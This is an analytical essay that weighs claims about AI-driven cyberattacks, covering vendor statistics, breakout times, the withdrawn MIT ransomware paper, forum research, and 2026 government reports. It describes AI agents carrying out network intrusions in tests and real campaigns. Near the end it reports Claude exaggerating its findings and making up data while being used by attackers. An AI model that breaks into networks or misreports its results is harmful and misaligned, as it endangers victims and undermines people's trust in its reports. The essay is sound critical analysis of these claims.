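*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest trial, with 7,700 participants. Given an email address, the researchers' system searched for information about its owner and had an LLM write a message to fit. According to Phishing Tackle, the personalized messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 experiment, and it supports the same explanation, that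 AI makes tailored phishing cheap enough to send to everyone. It doesn't show that AI writes better tailored messages than a skilled person does.

Francia and colleagues asked 180 US workers to rate LLM-written emails that drew on one of four levels of information about their jobs. Each extra level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so the study measured stated intentions rather than real clicks.

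### Data theft in 72 minutes

Palo Alto Networks' best-known figure of 2026 measures how quickly attackers steal data after breaking in. The company's *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents handled by its investigation team, Unit 42. Under the heading "AI Is Compressing the Attack Timeline", the company's summary gives 72 minutes as the time from first access to exfiltration, the copying of stolen data out of the network, "in the fastest cases". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that 72 minutes is the time for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes the year before. The figure doesn't show how much the other three quarters sped up, if at all.

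Palo Alto Networks wrote that it was seeing attackers use AI for reconnaissance, phishing, scripting and "operational execution". In its press release, *Unit 42 Report* (2026), it also wrote that attackers' use of AI was "accelerating attack speeds by 4x". But it didn't give the number of fast cases in which attackers had used AI in either the press release or the summary. To support the claim, it would also need the number for the slower cases, since AI would explain little of the difference in speed if it were just as common in those.

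Some of its other findings suggest explanations that don't require AI. Attacks through third-party online applications had grown 3.8-fold since 2022 and made up 23% of incidents. An intruder who gets into such an application may find the data there, without having to cross the victim's network first. Extortion through encryption was down 15%, as more attackers moved straight to stealing data. Identity weaknesses played a material part in nearly 90% of investigations, and an intruder with a working password can often start copying files at once. AI might have contributed to any of these changes, but the company would have to show how much.

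BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* applied the figure even more broadly, to AI-driven attacks in general, and its headline applied it to breaking in rather than to stealing data afterwards. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* also mentions simulated AI-assisted attacks that took less than 72 minutes. Simulations can show that attacks using AI can be this fast, but they can't establish what the attackers in the 750 incidents used.

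### Breakout time before and after ChatGPT

CrowdStrike has a longer record. Its average breakout time for intrusions by criminals, as opposed to states, has fallen every year since 2021.

| Year | Average breakout time | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

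SecurityBrief UK describes the latest change as a 65% improvement, which refers to the increase in speed. Breakout time fell by 40%. In CrowdStrike's 2026 press release, Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter adversary operations, spoke of "an AI arms race" and called breakout time the clearest signal of how intrusion had changed.

Fortune (2025) had already cited AI-polished emails and deepfakes as reasons for the fall to 48 minutes in 2024. This explanation is weak because the time is measured from when the intruder gets in. A more convincing email can get more attackers in, but it doesn't by itself make them move faster afterwards. For that, AI would have to help with the next steps, such as finding passwords or choosing the next machine.

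The best-known objection is from Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he argued that breakout times had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT and that CrowdStrike had offered little evidence that AI caused the later falls. Hutchins now works for Expel, which is itself a security company (Scholes, *AI malware*, 2026).

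The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. Only one interval in the series, from 2021 to 2022, comes before ChatGPT, and one interval can't establish a trend. The decline also sped up after 2022. If breakout time had kept falling by 14% a year, it would have been about 53 minutes in 2025, not 29. The steepest fall came in the latest year, as one would expect if attackers had needed time to adopt AI.

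Earlier figures might still support the claim that breakout time has long been declining. According to AlgeriaTech's *The 72-Minute Number, In Context*, CrowdStrike was still measuring it in hours in 2019, which would mean it fell a lot before ChatGPT. But this is a passing remark without an exact figure, and the earlier average may have covered a different mix of attackers.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* makes two further criticisms of Hutchins. One is that he dates attackers' access to generative AI too late: the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was available in preview from June 2021, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 that November. This weakens the case for calling 2022 a year without AI, although it is not evidence that intruders were using those tools. The other is that he accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times while rejecting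 its 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", which comes from the same telemetry. Here Hutchins has a reasonable defence: CrowdStrike can read breakout times from its logs, whereas it usually has to infer AI use. The two figures do share the same skewed sample of customers.

A plausible explanation for faster breakouts appears in CrowdStrike's own 2024 report, which said criminals were moving beyond malware to "faster, more effective means", including stolen credentials and access bought from other criminals. CrowdStrike's figures support this. Intrusions without malware made up 40% of detections in 2019, 62% in 2021 and 75% in 2023, so the shift was well under way before ChatGPT. But their share grew more slowly in the later years, just as breakout times began to fall faster, so the shift can't easily explain the whole fall in breakout times.

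Better defence could also lower the average breakout time. An intruder has no breakout time if defenders remove him before he reaches a second machine. If security teams respond sooner, they will remove more of the slow intruders this way, and the average will fall even if no attacker has changed speed.

The record times are even weaker evidence of AI. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike observed took 2 minutes and 7 seconds in 2023, 51 seconds in 2024 (CrowdStrike, 2025), and 27 seconds in 2025. A vendor that observes more intrusions has more chances to see a very quick one. Such speed also doesn't require AI. Hutchins pointed out that the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003, and that a simple script could probably automate the usual route through a company's network. An LLM is slower than a script, though it may cope better when something unexpected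 happens.

A comparison of AI and human attackers on the same networks would help most, but Hutchins looked for a reliable one and found none. In December 2026, Darktrace provided the AI half of such a comparison by testing AI agents in a laboratory network where they already controlled one machine. With Darktrace's automatic blocking switched off, agents in a simple setup usually reached the main server, taking a median of about 33 minutes and just over 10 at best. On the most heavily protected network, the slowest successful run took several hours. ARTEX, a more elaborate system of cooperating agents, never succeeded.

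Darktrace's 33 minutes can't be compared with CrowdStrike's 29, because Darktrace stopped timing much later in the attack and did not have human intruders attempt the same task. The test does show that AI agents can carry out this part of an intrusion quickly and with little human help. Darktrace also noted that attackers had been using ARTEX in real campaigns since at least August 2026, and had reportedly gained privileged access in under three hours in some of these intrusions. These campaigns could affect the average for 2026, but they are too recent to explain the fall in 2025.

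## The argument that vendors overstate the AI threat, and the replies

Most of the errors described so far run in one direction: a vendor or a journalist credited AI with more than the data showed. Critics say this is what one should expect from companies that sell protection against AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Vendors earn more when customers are afraid of AI-enabled attacks.
2. Vendors hold the data on attacks and decide how to publicize it.
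3. Outsiders can rarely check what vendors publish.
4. Errors that exaggerate the threat are therefore more likely to reach the public, and to stay uncorrected, than errors that understate it.

Vendors can overstate the threat without anyone lying. If ten analysts each make an honest but rough estimate and the marketing department promotes the most striking one, the published number will usually be too high, even when the ten errors cancel out on average.

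### Sales, publicity and checking

Vendors often put sales pitches inside their research. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, lists the company's products before and after the findings, along with phone numbers for its investigation team. A year earlier, the company had developed its own AI attack framework and told executives in *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) that AI agents could help attackers move 100 times faster.

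Hutchins, the researcher who disputed CrowdStrike's explanation of faster break-ins, wrote on his blog, MalwareTech, that few publications leave a vendor's lab without the marketing department adding something. He said people had many times quoted him an AI claim from a credible company, and when he asked the researcher who wrote the article, the researcher said they disagreed with the conclusion. His account can't be checked because he names nobody, but it fits the gaps between CrowdStrike's reports and its publicity.

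In one clear case of premature alarm, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, university researchers had built it as a prototype. The program ran an OpenAI model on the victim's own machine to write its attack scripts. The researchers could correct the record because they had written the program, but when a vendor publishes a count from its private telemetry, no one outside the company is in a similar position to correct it.

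Older research supports parts of the argument. In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why surveys of cybercrime losses tend to err upward. Nobody can report a negative loss, so nothing cancels out a large exaggeration, and the bias arises even if the surveyor has no commercial motive. If one person in a survey of 1,000 wrongly claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $50 to the average and, for a country with 200 million adults, $10 billion to the estimated total.

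*A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, found a commercial bias in vendors' public reports. The reports concentrated on threats to prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. So commercial interests seem to affect which threats vendors report, but that doesn't mean they exaggerate the threats they do cover.

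### The 80% ransomware figure

Critics' favourite example is a working paper published in April 2025 by a cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Two of the group's researchers wrote it with two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk management. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI, but they wrote in their summary that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

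The MIT paper arrived at its figure of 2,272 by labelling groups rather than examining attacks. The figure is exactly the sum of all the 2024 incidents it lists for eight groups, led by LockBit with 815, RansomHub with 548 and Akira with 314. The paper reports no test of whether AI played a part in any incident. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" probably has the same flaw, but CrowdStrike did describe how some of its groups had used AI. For Akira, the MIT paper's source is a web page whose title says the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the year after the incidents counted.

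The total of 2,811 is an even bigger problem. Siegel and colleagues present it as the number of recorded ransomware incidents, but the 2024 counts for the ten groups in a later table also add up to exactly 2,811. Those ten are the original eight plus Play, with 340 incidents, and Medusa, with 199. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the eight groups' share of incidents from ten large groups, with every other ransomware gang left out. The table's heading also labels all ten groups "AI associated", and on that basis the share would have been 100%.

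The paper's examples are no better. Siegel and colleagues describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. They cite SlashNext for a rise of more than 1,000% in AI-generated phishing emails, but SlashNext had counted malicious messages of all kinds. They cite Safe Security's own blog when recommending AI-driven tools for quantifying risk.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post that, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks.

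The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then publicly criticised the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes him as calling the findings "almost complete nonsense". He said the paper gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that the claim was untrue of many groups he monitored. He also pointed out that one of its examples, the malware Emotet, had disappeared years earlier. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as adding that incident response firms were still tracing break-ins to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This last point is weaker, because an attacker who gets in with a stolen password can still use AI afterwards.

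Beaumont also alleged undisclosed advisory ties between the MIT side and Safe Security. The paper's title page discloses the company's involvement by identifying two of the four authors as Safe Security staff, but it lists only MIT positions for the other two.

MIT removed the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author, told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. That position is reasonable, but it is far from the claim in the paper's title. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes the withdrawal as temporary, though no revised version seems to have appeared.

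This episode fits the incentive argument well, except that outsiders could check the figure by adding up the incidents the paper listed for each group. Even so, Sivesind's uncritical article appeared at least five months after the paper was published. Vendors' reports rarely contain this much detail, so similar mistakes in them would be much harder to find.

### Sceptical findings from a vendor

Vendors do not simply publish whatever sounds most alarming, as Unit 42's August 2026 study of malware shows. Its analysts collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, searched Palo Alto Networks' telemetry for them, and found that only 12 had turned up on customers' machines. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, samples that companies used to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec,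 a ransomware program that its developers probably wrote with an LLM's help.

These results are less reassuring than they look. The customer data end in June 2025, fourteen months before publication. Unit 42 also searched for exact digital fingerprints, which change whenever anyone alters the file, so its search would miss an attacker who used AI to produce a new version for each victim. AI is good at producing new versions quickly, and FunkSec's developers produced their seven versions in six days.

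Palo Alto Networks' executives sounded very different at a press briefing at about the same time. According to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sam Rubin, a senior vice president, called AI attacks "a generational shift in cybersecurity". He described an intruder who had used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in under ten hours, and estimated that this would once have taken at least ten days. Rubin was talking about agents in 2026 and the study was about malware up to mid-2025, so both could be right. But his ten-day figure is an estimate, not a count like the study's 12 samples.

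The company's experts also disagree about how to respond. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, senior director Andy Piazza says that demand for stories about AI's impact is driving a "hype cycle", and that media coverage makes AI-enabled campaigns look more prominent than they are. He had seen no meaningful change in attackers' capabilities. In the same article, his colleague Richard Emerson expects autonomous attacks to outpace human defenders and concludes that organizations must use AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks.

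Sceptical findings can help sales too. Unit 42 reported that the company's products had blocked every sample aimed at a customer. A vendor wants customers to worry about attackers, but also to believe that the product they already bought works. It can therefore have a commercial reason to say that AI malware is nothing new, so readers can't tell from a vendor's motive alone which way a particular figure is wrong.

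### What criminals write on their own forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), who have no security product to sell, studied the question through criminals' online discussions in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They used quantitative and qualitative methods to analyse CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The collection covers over 15 years, so they could compare the arrival of generative AI with earlier waves of automation.

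The researchers considered two ways in which AI might change cybercrime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person buys a packaged system that does the work of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots make it easier for beginners to start, but the business stays much the same. By March 2026, the researchers had found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime, or that people were widely using it to make up for a lack of skill. Mostly, people who could already program were using it to check for errors and look up commands, as they had previously done with websites. Beginners got little from it, because ready-made attack scripts worked better.

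Hughes and colleagues found that AI did make a difference in work that was already heavily automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts, as well as in some romance scams and the mass production of opening messages to victims. This is consistent with the phishing experiments, in which AI made tailored messages very cheap. Most of the criminals used ordinary commercial products, whose safety restrictions seemed to be limiting the harm.

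The study is good evidence against the claim that AI has turned many novices into capable hackers. It provides almost no evidence about CrowdStrike's claims about North Korean and Russian state groups, because Hughes and colleagues left out states and serious organized crime. Forum posts are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because someone who has built a profitable AI system has good reason not to explain it to competitors.

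### The critics' interests and AI-run security teams

Critics can have commercial interests too. Hutchins's employer, Expel, sells monitoring and response as an outsourced SOC. He presented many of the same arguments in a keynote at Zero Trust World 2026, a conference run by ThreatLocker, whose software blocks programs that the customer hasn't approved. In his article, he recommends preventive controls and warns against replacing SOC analysts with AI, advice that both companies could use in their marketing. But he also complains that organizations rely on SOCs as a substitute for basic security, which goes against Expel's commercial interest. His motives, like the vendors', are a reason to check his claims but don't make them false.

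Hutchins mainly criticizes the "AI SOC", a service in which AI agents replace human analysts or do most of their work. Vendors argue that attackers now move at machine speed, so only AI can keep up. On MalwareTech, Hutchins replied that reading alerts is only part of the job. Someone still has to isolate the infected machines and change the stolen passwords, and many organizations hold meetings first. If this takes 30 minutes and the average intruder reaches a second machine in 29, the response is too late even if AI assesses the alert instantly.

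This is a strong point about where the delays are. But 29 minutes is only an average, and a quicker verdict would still help against slower intruders. Hutchins accepts that any gain in speed is useful if accuracy doesn't suffer. He also overstates how slow the models are. He calculates that an LLM would need 20 seconds to four and a half minutes to assess attack data as long as his article, but he uses models' writing speed, and they read much faster.

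He proposes instead to prevent password theft and to let existing software cut off a machine automatically when it detects an attempt. Neither step requires generative AI. He adds that nobody has shown that an AI SOC can beat an AI attacker, because real AI attackers are so rare.

To support his view of attackers, Hutchins cited a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. Hutchins put the cost at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success and thought a criminal could hire several people for that.

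In the same test, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and it was still improving when it reached the spending limit. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the result is better read as a minimum for what AI can do now. However, a real network with alert defenders would be harder to attack, and a model's capability is not evidence of widespread criminal use.

### Attacks by AI agents in autumn 2026

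Vendors can exaggerate AI's role in the attacks they count and still miss many other attacks that used AI. The problem can therefore be real and growing even if vendors' publicity overstates it, and by late 2026 government agencies were reporting that it was.

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) gives the most specific account. In November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. Two days earlier, the agency had written that every attack had succeeded, and it didn't explain the change. It also said that the number of freely available AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

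Italy's incident response team reported that in cases it had observed directly, AI agents had broken into many systems within hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. India's agency also issued a warning, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

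These agencies don't sell security products, so the incentive argument applies to them much less. They still have some incentive to overstate threats, since an agency probably gets more blame for missing one than for issuing an unnecessary warning. The British statement also gives the direction of the change but not its size. Still, several governments reported similar attacks within a few weeks, and the Italian team had seen them itself, which is better evidence than anything in the vendors' press releases.

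The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It collects published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, and lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%).

The database has some of the same problems as its sources. Its compilers warn that they count what people noticed and wrote up, and more companies now have a reason to look for such cases. Only 57 of the 289 incidents since 2023 have two or more independent publishers. The compilers do grade the evidence, though, and rate 146 incidents as confirmed, sometimes based on recovered prompts or an AI provider's records. It is also easier to tell that AI agents ran an attack than that AI wrote a script with tidy comments.

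Companies with something to sell still provide many of the details about AI-enabled attacks. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' tools were fast but left obvious traces. Google sells security services as well as AI. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes another campaign, in which an attacker used AI agents and manual work to try to exploit more than 460 targets. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. That count is a closer measure of the harm than the number of targets, which shows how easily the attacker could make attempts.

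AI developers have their own reasons to make their models sound powerful. When Anthropic reported that state-sponsored attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, critics complained that it had published no technical traces that others could check. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, which made the model look less capable.

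In September 2026, Hutchins wrote that attackers were not adopting AI at scale and promised to be among the first to raise the alarm if that changed. Britain dates its marked rise to the same month, so this part of his case may have become outdated almost as soon as he published it. His practical advice has held up better. According to The Hacker News, the British agency found attackers exploiting old weaknesses such as missing passwords, badly configured systems and credentials left in shared code. Organizations can fix all of these without buying an AI product.
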